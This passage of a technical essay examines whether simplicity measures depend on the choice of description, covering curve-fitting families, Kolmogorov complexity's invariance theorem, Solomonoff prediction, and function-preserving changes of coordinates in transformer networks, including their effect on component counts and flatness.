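### The same family in new variables, or a new family

When we change variables, we can either translate the families we already have or apply our old recipe, such as "use straight lines", to the new variables. Translating a family smoothly does not change its dimension, but reapplying the recipe gives a different family. The table shows both cases for w = y − x², and its last column gives each family's prediction from the two trailer points.

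| Family | Written with y | Written with w | Dimension | y at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in y | y = a + bx | w = a + bx − x² | 2 | 0 |
| Lines in w | y = a + bx + x² | w = a + bx | 2 | 2 |
| Parabolas and lines | y = a + bx + cx² | w = a + bx + (c − 1)x² | 3 | any value |

The formulas differ between the second and third columns, but the dimension and the prediction stay the same. The prediction does change between the first and second rows, because these are two different families that happen to have the same dimension.

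The dimension of a fixed family is therefore an invariant, meaning it is the same in every smooth description of that family. Forster's reply establishes this and so refutes De Vito's claim that the count is conventional. But no invariant of a family determines whether that family belongs on the list of candidates. Priest's argument still holds, because people who prefer different variables list different families, and Akaike's criterion gives the same score to two families with the same dimension and the same fit.

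The same distinction explains why turning the axes changed the number of components in the two-dimensional example. The activation (3, 0) is three times the direction (1, 0), and this stays true when we write both in the new coordinates, so the activation still needs only one component. The count rose to two only because we replaced the old directions in the list with the new axes.

Statisticians who assign probabilities to parameter values before seeing the data face the same choice. Larski quotes a puzzle about a mixture of wine and water that contains at most three times as much of one as of the other. If we spread probability evenly over the ratio of wine to water, the chance that this ratio is at most 2 is 5/8. If we spread it evenly over the ratio of water to wine, the chance of the same event is 15/16. Translating the first distribution into the second variable would have kept the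 answer at 5/8, but spreading probability evenly over the second variable gives a different distribution. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes not Bust!*, defend a rival to Akaike's criterion that measures a theory by the length of a message stating the theory and then the data. The message length also stays the same when we transform the parameters, provided that we translate the initial probabilities, but we still have to choose those probabilities.

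### Where the list of families comes from

Forster and Sober knew that a badly chosen list could make the criterion fail. After looking at the trailer data, an analyst could add a family whose only member is y = 1/x. It has no adjustable parameters and fits perfectly, so no other family can score better. To prevent this, Larski proposes drawing up the list without using the data and counting any constant the analyst could have adjusted at some stage.

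This stops an analyst from hiding parameters, but it does not settle which variables to use. André Kukla pointed out that fixing one coefficient of a parabola gives a family with as many adjustable parameters as the straight lines. The lines in w are a family of this kind. Forster answered that such a family, picked at random, will on average predict less accurately than the straight lines. Kieseppä objected that someone might have put the family on the list before seeing any data. A person who had always measured positions from the accelerating vehicle would have done so.

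In routine work, the list of candidate families is often chosen for convenience. Larski describes a standard data set in which statisticians use four ingredients to predict the heat that 13 samples of cement gave off as they hardened. If they consider only weighted sums of the ingredients, the list has 15 families. Akaike's criterion ranks a family with three ingredients first, while a version corrected for small samples ranks one with two first. Neither ranking shows whether squares or logarithms of the ingredients would have done better, because no family on the list contains them.

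Bonk would rely on the track record of each type of function. Electrical engineers, for example, use sine curves because sine curves have worked for them before. Bonk compares this criterion to Goodman's entrenchment, and like entrenchment, it would favour other functions if scientific practice had developed differently.

Norton looks instead for facts about the process that produced the data. If a signal weakens because a medium absorbs it, the logarithm of its intensity falls linearly with distance. If it weakens because it spreads out in space, the logarithm of its intensity is linear in the logarithm of distance instead. In the trailer example, a vehicle whose engine delivers constant power against a drag proportional to the number of trailers, x, moves at a speed proportional to 1/x. If we know this, we have a reason before counting any parameters to use the time per kilometre and to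 predict a speed of 1/3.

If Norton is right, a preference for few parameters leads to the truth only where the truth is already simple in the chosen variables, and a general defence of the preference looks circular. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) replies that mathematical guarantees can justify the preference as a rule of method even if they hold only relative to a model. But this justification starts from an already chosen model, so it does not answer De Vito's second claim.

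## Kolmogorov complexity and the constant that the invariance theorem leaves open

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This measure covers everything a computer can produce, while a statistician's list of families always leaves some curves out. The length depends on the programming language, but all three proved versions of a theorem that limits how much the choice of language can matter.

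### The shortest program

To apply the measure, we first write the object as a string of bits, x. A machine U takes another string p, its program, and either stops with an output U(p) or runs for ever. The Kolmogorov complexity of x on U is the length of the shortest program that outputs x:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where |p| is the number of bits in p. A string that repeats 01 half a million times has a million bits, but a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT2C2*, give a less obvious case, the first forty binary digits of π after the point. People see no pattern in them, yet a program that computes π can print them, and with hardly any change it can print the first forty million.

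No machine can make every string simple. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string has no program shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The choice of machine affects which strings have such short programs.

A machine is universal if it can simulate every other machine. This is possible because a string of bits can encode any machine's rules. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives Python, Lisp, the typesetting system TeX and the video game Minecraft as examples of systems that can compute whatever any computer can.

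### Putting an interpreter in front

The proof of the theorem uses Solomonoff's version of universality, which Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, compare with Kolmogorov's. For every machine V there must be a string v such that

U(vp) = V(p) for every program p

where vp is v followed by p. Solomonoff described v as "translation instructions", and a programmer would call it an interpreter. If U runs Lisp and V runs Python, then v is a Python interpreter written in Lisp.

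Now let p be the shortest program for x on V, so that |p| = K_V(x). If we put v in front of p, U also outputs x. The shortest program on U can't be longer than this one, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v|

The length of v does not depend on x. If V is universal as well, it has an interpreter u for U, and the same argument gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |u|. Let c be the larger of |u| and |v|. Then

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

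The invariance theorem says that switching from one universal reference machine to another changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose the reference machine non-arbitrarily. But he expected reasonable choices to give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes.

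The proof requires Solomonoff's condition that a machine can run another machine's program unchanged behind a prefix. The ability to compute everything is not enough. Suppose a machine accepts only programs in which every bit appears twice in a row, and then runs the undoubled program on U. It can compute whatever U can, but it fails the condition because U's programs must be doubled before it can run them. Its shortest programs are twice as long as U's, so the difference between the two complexities grows with the complexity itself.

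Bauwens and colleagues asked whether a stricter definition would narrow the choice of reference machine. They call a machine optimal if the complexities it assigns exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Some optimal machines are not universal in Solomonoff's sense. But for each of them, some universal machine gives every string exactly the same complexity, so requiring universality doesn't rule out any of the candidate complexity measures.

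### When the order of two strings can change

Suppose K_U(x) = 900, K_U(y) = 1,000 and c = 300, which is in the range Kolmogorov thought reasonable. On V, the complexity of x can then lie anywhere from 600 to 1,200 and that of y anywhere from 700 to 1,300. The theorem therefore allows K_V(x) = 1,100 and K_V(y) = 800, which would make y the simpler string on V.

In general, if y scores g bits more than x on U, changing the machine can raise the score of x by at most c and lower that of y by at most c. The gap on V is therefore at least g − 2c, and the order is certain to survive only if

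g > 2c

With c = 300, the gap has to exceed 600 bits. If we know the length of each interpreter, we can replace 2c with |u| + |v|. With a smaller gap, a given pair of machines may still agree, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how much a string's complexity can differ between two universal machines. Let s be a record of a million coin tosses, and let U_nice be an ordinary universal machine on which s has a complexity of about a million bits. Müller defines a second machine, U_bad, that outputs s when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, U_bad ignores that bit and runs the rest on U_nice. U_bad is therefore universal, and no string's complexity is more than one bit higher on U_bad than on U_nice. But the complexity of s falls from about a million bits to one. To imitate U_bad, U_nice needs an interpreter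 that contains s, so c is about a million.

The same trick works for any string, and also for the order of two strings. Delahaye and Zenil (2008) point out in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* that whenever one string is simpler than another on some universal machine, we can construct a universal machine that reverses the order. They hoped to exclude such constructions by looking for models of computation that agree without having been designed to. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and all 256 of the simplest cellular automata (rows of cells that update according to their neighbours), and recorded how often each short string appeared in the output, since strings that appear often should be simple. For three-bit strings, the two models' frequency rankings differed in places, but they matched once the researchers grouped each string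 with its mirror image and with the string obtained by swapping 0 and 1. This is weak evidence, because three-bit strings form only three such groups, and two unrelated rankings of three groups agree one time in six. The researchers had also picked two models that were already standard.

Even small differences in complexity can result from the choice of universal machine. Bauwens and colleagues note that on some universal machines every string has even complexity, and on others every string has odd complexity.

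*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) cites the theorem to support the claim that Kolmogorov complexity does not essentially depend on the choice of machine. This holds for results about how complexity grows as strings get longer, because a fixed constant can't change a rate of growth. But the theorem doesn't settle which of two explanations of a given network is simpler unless c is known and the gap between their complexities is large enough.

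The theorem also takes the string x as given, but someone has to choose how to encode the object as a string. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) gives the example of quantifiers, words such as "all" and "most". Different ways of writing them as binary strings can rank their complexities differently, so the ranking can still depend on the choice of encoding even though the choice of language seemed not to matter.

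### Do different machines agree in the end?

A common reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering once there is enough data. Solomonoff had designed his measure for prediction, where this reply is easiest to test. He gave each finite string b the weight

λ_U(b) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over the minimal programs that make U print something beginning with b ("minimal" means that no shorter beginning of the program would do). This is roughly the chance that U prints b when we feed it coin tosses. Short programs contribute most, so strings with short programs get more weight. To predict the next bit after b, we compare the weights of b followed by 0 and b followed by 1.

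Suppose the first ten bits are all zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones, because the second program needs a counter. Solomonoff's method on a Python-like machine therefore predicts another zero. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls such a machine "natural" and contrasts it with a "gruesome" one. On the gruesome machine, switching after ten places is a basic operation and printing more zeros takes extra instructions, so the method can predict a one. This is Goodman's symmetry between green and grue, with instructions in place of predicates.

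But the invariance theorem limits how long the gruesome machine can go on making bad predictions. If U can imitate V with an interpreter of c bits, then every program for V is also a program for U that is c bits longer, so

λ_U(b) ≥ 2^(−c) λ_V(b) for every b

Suppose c is 300 and V predicts every bit of a sequence correctly with near certainty. Each time U gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, λ_U falls by at least half while λ_V hardly changes. This can happen at most about 300 times, however long the sequence is. Neth describes a more general result by the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two sets of prior probabilities agree on which events have probability zero, then with probability one their largest disagreement about any event shrinks to zero as the data accumulate. Solomonoff's priors all meet this condition once we rescale them to be proper probabilities.

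Agreement in the long run does not help anyone choose now, because the 300 bad predictions might all still lie ahead. Neth notes that after any finite number of green emeralds, such agreement gives no reason to expect the next one to be green rather than blue.

Neth mainly objects that nobody can use these priors. Calculating λ_U(b) exactly requires knowing which programs eventually print b, and no algorithm can work this out for every program. We could instead search for a limited time and use the shortest program found so far, but Neth argues that this gives up the guarantee of convergence.

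The argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior P, it builds a sequence D one bit at a time. The next bit is 1 if P gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. A computer can produce D, since it can calculate P. But P never gives the next bit of D a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. If P treats every bit as a fair coin toss, D consists entirely of zeros. P then gives each new zero a probability of one half, however many came before it. A prior that gives the all-zeros sequence a probability of one always predicts the next zero with probability one, so the gap between the two priors' predictions never shrinks.

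Two approximations to Solomonoff's prior can likewise exclude different sequences, and then the result of Blackwell and Dubins does not apply to them. Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that if one prior allows something that a second excludes, the first must give positive probability to a future in which more shared evidence moves the two towards complete disagreement. We could require all acceptable approximations to exclude the same sequences, but that would assume in advance that certain computable patterns do not occur, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to make no such assumption.

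We are therefore left with priors that converge but can't be computed, and computable approximations that may not converge. Neth doubts that any physical agent could hold an uncomputable prior, which counts against the reply that such a prior represents what we believe and the approximations are only tools for reporting it. The argument does not show that two sensible approximations will diverge, since it counts any computable prior as an approximation. But any measure of simplicity that researchers can apply to a network is computable, so the convergence of Solomonoff's priors does not guarantee that such measures will converge.

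### Computers that imitate each other at random

Ideally, we would have a reason to reject U_bad from the start. Müller noticed that U_bad needs only one bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general the ones that are hard to imitate. If so, we could measure how natural a machine is without first choosing a reference machine.

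Müller turned this idea into a random walk over all universal computers. Each step fixes the first bit of the current computer's input, which leaves a new computer that reads only the rest. If both values of the bit leave a universal computer, a fair coin toss decides between them; if only one does, the walk takes that one. From U_bad the walk goes straight to U_nice, because fixing the first bit as 0 would leave a computer that can only print s. To get back to U_bad, the coin tosses would have to produce an interpreter of about a million bits.

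Müller hoped that this walk would have a stationary distribution. This is a set of probabilities, one for each computer, that add up to one and stay the same after another step. Computers like U_bad would have tiny probabilities. We could then use these probabilities to average a string's weight over all computers, and the result would not depend on any single reference machine.

But no stationary distribution exists. To prove this, Müller constructed an endless chain of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. M₁ reads one bit, M₂ reads two, and Mᵢ reads i bits. If all the bits it reads are zeros, Mᵢ turns into a fixed universal computer, which is why every computer in the chain is universal. Otherwise it turns into the next computer in the chain. The chance of leaving the chain at Mᵢ is 2^(−i), which shrinks so quickly that the chance of never leaving is

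1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289

A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has about a 29 per cent chance of moving along the chain forever without returning. Because the walk can get from any universal computer to any other, the probability of finding it at any given computer falls to zero in the long run, and these limiting probabilities can't add up to one. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each member mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

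The walk has a stationary distribution on some smaller sets of computers. In one example, every computer in the set returns to a fixed universal machine whenever a certain string of bits appears in its input, so the walk can't drift away. But someone has to choose the set, and Müller proves, by renaming outputs, that no set is uniquely natural. Suppose we apply a computable permutation of strings, such as exchanging every 0 with a 1, to everything the computers in the set print. The modified computers simulate each other exactly as the originals did, so they also have a stationary distribution, but each string's original probability now goes to the string that replaced it.

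Renaming is the same as choosing another encoding. Müller's example is the exact state of the particles in a box of gas, which we might write down with the positions first or with the velocities first. The same state can be a simple string in one encoding and a complicated string in the other. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail, but the theorems cover only computers that imitate each other, so the wider conclusion rests on an analogy. The analogy is convincing for any method that uses only the relations between computers, because renaming leaves those relations unchanged. It might not apply to a method that also uses facts about the objects, such as what our instruments measure directly.

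### Occam's razor and the laws of nature

Some writers have used Solomonoff's theory to justify Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs their argument in two steps. The first is that Solomonoff's predictors favour sequences with short programs. The second is that these predictors are reliable, because their predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the data source is effective, meaning that a computer can approximate its probabilities from below. The conclusion is that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth in essentially every case.

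Sterkenburg's objection relies on a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter. A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of possible sources, gives each a weight, and averages their predictions using those weights. The theorem is that Solomonoff's predictors, taken over all universal machines, are exactly the Bayesian predictors that list every effective source and use effective weights. Choosing a reference machine is therefore the same as choosing the weights, and there is no more reason to call one machine objective than one set of weights.

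In these terms the argument is much less impressive. The predictors are built on the assumption that the source is effective, and they are reliable if it is. Any Bayesian predictor with a countable list of possible sources is likewise reliable if the true source is on its list, whether or not the list has anything to do with simplicity. If W is the weight it gives to the true source, its total expected error over all future predictions is at most −log₂ W bits. For a source with a weight of 2^(−300), the error can be as much as 300 bits, as with the 300-bit interpreter in the earlier example.

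Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff spent a long time looking for an objective reference machine and later regarded the choice of machine as a form of prior information. Sterkenburg still sees some value in the theory. If every prediction method that people could use is effective, then Solomonoff's predictors will eventually do as well as any of them. But this is a claim about what people can calculate, and gives no reason to think the world is simple.

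Wheeler (2016), in *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*, finds more use for the theorem. Wheeler wants to keep Lewis's best-system account of laws without natural properties, and proposes that the simplest system is the one that compresses the data most. Wheeler accepts that the invariance theorem alone does not defeat the one-line theory "everything is F". In a finite universe the data have a finite length, so the constant c can be large enough for the language itself to contain all of them. It is also unrealistic to assume that scientists who use different vocabularies are compressing the same string, since each describes the world in their own terms.

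Wheeler therefore adds the cost of translation. Suppose that scientist A has a theory T_A and scientist B has a rival T_B in another vocabulary. A compares the lengths of

- T_A
- T_B together with a program that translates from B's language into A's

as two ways to produce A's own data. If T_A takes 10,000 bits, T_B takes 6,000 and the translation program takes 1,500, then B's theory wins by 2,500 bits according to A's own standard. Wheeler says that nobody adopts "everything is F" because nobody can write the translation program. Even if somebody could, it would be about as long as a definition of F.

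The test does not always produce a winner. If T_A takes 6,500 bits and each translation program takes 1,500, A compares 6,500 with 7,500 and keeps T_A, while B compares 6,000 with 8,000 and keeps T_B. Wheeler treats such cases as ties, to be broken on other grounds, such as how well each theory fits with the rest of science. Speakers of unusual languages can therefore keep them when switching would save few bits. When switching saves enough, the test gives a reason to change vocabulary that even someone who prefers the old one can accept, since the new theory counts as simpler only if it is still shorter after adding the bits needed to translate the new words.

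### Why a count of components is different

The invariance theorem needs a universal machine, so none of this carries over directly to a count of components. Romano and colleagues point out that a universal machine can imitate a more limited machine M, so K_U(x) ≤ K_M(x) + c, but there need not be a bound in the other direction. They deliberately accepted this loss when they designed a language for the patterns that people notice in sequences, using operations such as printing and repeating. The language can produce every binary string, and a computer can quickly find the shortest description of each one. But it can't compute π, so the digits of π look random in it, as they do to people. Between two limited languages, there may be no constant bound at all.

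A list of components in a fixed basis is a very limited language, in which each entry consists of an axis and a number. Such lists can describe every activation vector, at least up to rounding, but the language has no instruction for specifying a rotation once and applying it to everything that follows. No prefix can therefore turn the language of one basis into the language of another, so the proof of the invariance theorem, which requires such a prefix, doesn't apply.

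This is a worked example, not a published result. Suppose a layer has 1,280 units, every activation vector has exactly one nonzero coordinate in the native basis, and a number takes 16 bits. Naming one of 1,280 axes takes 11 bits, so describing each vector takes 27. If an analyst sees the same vectors only after a random rotation, almost all 1,280 coordinates of each vector are nonzero. The component count per vector rises from 1 to about 1,280, and listing the coordinates takes 1,280 × 16 = 20,480 bits, which is 20,453 more than before. The excess grows with the number of vectors, to about 20 million bits for a thousand and 20 billion for a million, so no constant can bound it.

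A universal language can state the rotation once. The first axis of a rotated basis in n dimensions takes n − 1 numbers to specify. The second takes n − 2, because it must be at right angles to the first, and so on. For n = 1,280 the total is

1,279 + 1,278 + … + 1 = 1,280 × 1,279 / 2 = 818,560 numbers

or about 13.1 million bits at 16 bits each. After that, every vector costs 27 bits again. Each vector saves 20,453 bits, so the rotation has paid for itself after about 640 vectors.

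| Number of vectors | Sparse basis | Rotated basis, listing every coordinate | Rotated basis, stating the rotation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,700 bits | 2.05 million bits | 13.1 million bits |
| 1,000 | 27,000 bits | 20.5 million bits | 13.1 million bits |
| 1,000,000 | 27 million bits | 20.5 billion bits | 40.1 million bits |

A rotation takes about n²/2 numbers and each vector saves about n, so the break-even point is roughly n/2 vectors and hardly depends on the precision. The calculation leaves out the short program that applies the rotation, and in practice the rotation would need somewhat more than 16 bits per number to keep rounding errors from building up. A program could also be made shorter by writing out each direction only when a vector first uses it. If the rotation came from a random-number generator, the program could store the generator and its starting value instead,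 which would take far less than 13.1 million bits.

With a universal language, two analysts who start from different bases can differ by at most a fixed amount. The 13.1 million bits come to about 13 bits per vector for a million vectors, and about a hundredth of a bit per vector for a billion. If the analysts instead count components, each in their own basis, they will disagree by a factor of about 1,280 no matter how much data they collect.

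An analyst can get most of this benefit without a universal language by searching over many bases and counting the description of the selected basis toward the total length, as Wheeler's test counts the translation. The analyst still has to decide which bases to include, as in the two-dimensional example. An analyst can also collect as many activation vectors as they want, but a network has only one set of weights, so a constant of 13 million bits may not become negligible in a description of the weights.

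## Changes of coordinates that leave a network's behaviour unchanged

When two analysts count components in different bases and disagree, the network's computation might give a reason to prefer one basis. To check, we can rewrite the network's weights in the other basis and see whether it still gives the same output on every input. If it does, the change is function-preserving, and the computation gives no reason to prefer either basis. For a transformer, we can work out which changes are function-preserving by examining each of its parts.

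### Rotating the residual stream

Every block of a transformer reads the residual stream vector h through one matrix and writes its result back through another. In an MLP, W₁ reads and W₂ writes. Choose any invertible matrix A and make these replacements in every block:

- writing matrices: W₂ → AW₂ (and b₂ → Ab₂)
- reading matrices: W₁ → W₁A⁻¹

The embedding, which gives each token its first vector, counts as a writing matrix, and the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a score for each token, counts as a reading matrix. The stream therefore starts as Ah instead of h. Each block still receives W₁A⁻¹Ah = W₁h, but adds AΔh instead of Δh, so the stream stays at A times its old value through every layer. The factor A⁻¹ in the unembedding cancels A at the end, leaving the output unchanged.

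Real transformers also normalise the stream before each block reads it, and this restricts A. A common form is RMSNorm:

n(h) = h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

and d is the number of coordinates. Suppose d = 2 and A doubles the first coordinate. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) normalise to (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) both before and after the stretch, so the reading matrices would need no correction. But (1, 1) normalises to itself, while the stretched vector (2, 1) normalises to (1.26, 0.63), so here they would need one. No single matrix can do both. The correction works for every h only if A changes all lengths by the same factor, which leaves rotations and a uniform change of scale. *ARO* (2026) describes the result as a coupled rotation of all the matrices that touch the stream.

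Most models multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain after normalising, so the analyst has to merge these gains into the reading matrices before rotating. Some models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This removes the component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so only rotations that keep that direction in place work without further adjustment.

Elhage and colleagues tested the rotation on a trained language model that used RMSNorm with a single gain. They multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The model's test loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token, was about 3.02 before the change. The rotations raised the loss slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

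### Inside an attention head

An attention block consists of several heads. For each token, a head computes a query W_Q h, a key W_K h and a value W_V h, each with k coordinates, where k is much smaller than d. The score between tokens i and j is the product of i's query and j's key, divided by √k:

(W_Q hᵢ)ᵀ(W_K hⱼ)/√k = hᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)hⱼ/√k

The head turns the scores into weights that add up to one, averages the values using those weights, and writes the result to the stream through an output matrix W_O. The scores depend only on the product W_QᵀW_K, so for any invertible k × k matrix G we can make the replacement

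W_Q → GW_Q, W_K → (G⁻¹)ᵀW_K

because (GW_Q)ᵀ(G⁻¹)ᵀW_K = W_QᵀGᵀ(Gᵀ)⁻¹W_K = W_QᵀW_K. For the values, averaging commutes with any matrix, so W_V → GW_V and W_O → W_OG⁻¹ leave the output unchanged. We can choose this second G independently of the first. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the head's output can identify only the product of the value and output matrices, and neither matrix separately. An analyst who calls the third coordinate of a head's value vector a component is therefore describing one of infinitely many equivalent choices.

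*Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* proves that, for generic weights (all weights outside an exceptional set), reordering the heads is the only other freedom of this kind in a multi-head attention layer. Many current models have less freedom because they use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position. G then has to commute with all these rotations. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the only rotations left are separate ones within each pair. A head with 128 coordinates has 64 such angles, compared with 8,128 for an unrestricted rotation. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) adds that multiplying all of a head's queries by a constant and dividing its keys by the same constant also leaves the head's behaviour unchanged. Rotary embeddings don't restrict the changes of coordinates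 allowed for the values.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

In an MLP, a nonlinear function stands between the reading and the writing matrix. Let z be the vector of inputs to the ReLU neurons. If we replace z with Gz, we can compensate in W₂ only if some matrix H satisfies

ReLU(Gz) = H ReLU(z) for every z

If a row of G mixes two neurons, the new neuron computes ReLU(g₁z₁ + g₂z₂) with g₁ and g₂ both nonzero. Its graph bends along the line g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ = 0, but a sum of multiples of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂) can bend only where z₁ = 0 or z₂ = 0. Each row of G can therefore have only one nonzero entry. That entry must be positive, because ReLU(−z) is nonzero when z is negative, where every multiple of ReLU(z) is zero. The remaining changes are reordering the neurons and multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c while dividing its outgoing weights by c.

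The following network with two neurons shows what a rotation does:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

If we turn the hidden axes by 45 degrees and turn the outgoing weights to match, the neurons compute ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) and ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/√2), and their outgoing weights change from 1 and 1 to √2 and 0. The network is now

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Without the ReLUs, both networks would compute x₁ + x₂. With them, f and g agree when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, but at (1, −1) f gives 1 and g gives 0. Only one neuron in the rotated network, g, affects the output, so g looks simpler, but it computes a different function from f.

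This argument covers linear changes to a hidden layer. Two sets of weights might also give the same function in other ways, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no other weight changes preserve the function unless two neurons switch on and off along the same boundary. Deeper networks can have hidden symmetries. For instance, if a neuron never switches on, we can change its weights slightly without affecting the function.

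Other nonlinear functions allow different changes. Tanh neurons allow sign flips but not rescaling. Many recent language models use SwiGLU blocks, in which each hidden coordinate is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear term. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that we can rescale the linear term if we leave the gate unchanged. None of these functions allows a general rotation of the hidden layer.

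### What the vocabulary fixes

When we rotate the residual stream, we also have to rotate the embedding and the unembedding, but the list of tokens stays the same. The model's score for a token is the dot product of that token's unembedding vector and the final normalised vector, and this product is the same in every version of the network. "The direction that favours 'Paris' over 'London'" therefore refers to the same direction in every version, although its coordinates differ. The tokens have the role that the rest of science had in Norton's discussion of grue, because they are outside the part we rewrote.

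Only the differences between the token vectors u_t matter here, because adding the same vector to every u_t changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. There are also far too many anchored directions for them to be a set of axes. The models trained in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) have 50,257 tokens and 768 coordinates.

The anchoring is direct only at the two ends of the network. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that the predicted log probabilities are linear in the final vector, up to a shared constant, but not in the vectors of earlier layers, which still pass through nonlinear blocks. Oskin compared two models trained from different random seeds, after aligning them by their unembeddings, and found that their directions for concepts in the middle layers were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. *Polymorphism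 Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that, across models of the same architecture, directions tied to shared input or output weights stay in place while interior directions rotate.

### Which measures of simplicity survive

We can test a measure of simplicity by applying each function-preserving change and checking whether the measure stays the same. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a special set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In each column of the table, the measure applies to the weights, activations or directions that the change affects.

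| Measure | Rotating the residual stream | Changing the basis inside a head | Rescaling ReLU neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero weights or activations | changes | changes | same |
| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) of weights or activations | changes | changes | changes |
| Singular values of one weight matrix | same | changes | changes |
| Singular values of a head's query–key or value–output product | same | same | same |
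| Rank of a weight matrix | same | same | same |
| Angles between directions | same | changes | changes |
| Flatness, as curvature of the loss | same | changes | changes |
| Local learning coefficient | same | same | same |

The first row shows why counting active neurons is safer than counting active coordinates of the residual stream. Rescaling a neuron cannot make a zero activation nonzero, whereas rotating the stream can. But rescaling does change the L1 norm, which researchers often use as a substitute for a count. For example, a neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 5 to the L1 norm of the weights, but it contributes 5.5 if we double the first weight and halve the second.

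As with curve fitting, these results assume that the analyst applies the old method to the new coordinates. If we instead rotate an SAE's dictionary together with the residual stream, the count does not change.

We can make any measure give the same value for all equivalent versions of a network by taking its lowest value over those versions, much as Scorzato takes the shortest of all equivalent formulations of a theory. For the neuron with weights 2 and 3, the lowest L1 norm is 2√6, or about 4.9, when both weights equal √6. But the L1 norm and the number of nonzero weights can be lowest in different versions, so we still have to justify our choice of measure.

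### Flat minima

Flatness has the longest history of the measures in the table. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, and a minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that flat minima are simple because we can write down their weights with less precision, which shortens the description. They expected networks at flat minima to do better on new data, and in later experiments such networks often did.

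Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling the neurons undermines this explanation. Their argument is easiest to follow in a toy network that computes b·ReLU(ax), with positive weights a and b. If its only training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss is (ab − 1)², and the fit is perfect whenever ab = 1. One common measure of curvature is the trace of the Hessian, which here is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to a and b. At a perfect fit it equals

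2(a² + b²)

The curvature is 4 for a = b = 1 and about 200 for a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the two networks give the same output on every input. Dinh and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, any minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent minimum with as much curvature as we like.

They examined two other definitions of flatness. The first is the volume of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays within ε of its minimum value. In the toy network, this region is a strip around the curve ab = 1, which narrows so slowly as a grows that its area is infinite. The volume is also infinite for ReLU networks with one hidden layer whenever neither weight matrix is zero, so all their minima are equally flat by this definition. The second definition uses the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. We can shrink the first layer until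 the point where all its weights are zero lies within that distance. The network at that point gives the same output for every input, so the highest loss is at least the loss of that constant network.

Dinh and colleagues concluded that flatness has no meaning until we specify the parameterisation. They also pointed out that we can replace the weights with any other set of parameters for the same functions, and so make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp. They did not dispute that minima that did well in experiments had tended to be flat.

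*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) corrects the definition for rescaling by multiplying each second derivative by the sizes of the two weights involved. In the toy network this gives a²·2b² + b²·2a² = 4(ab)², which is 4 at every perfect fit. But a rotation can still change the result because it changes the sizes of the individual weights.

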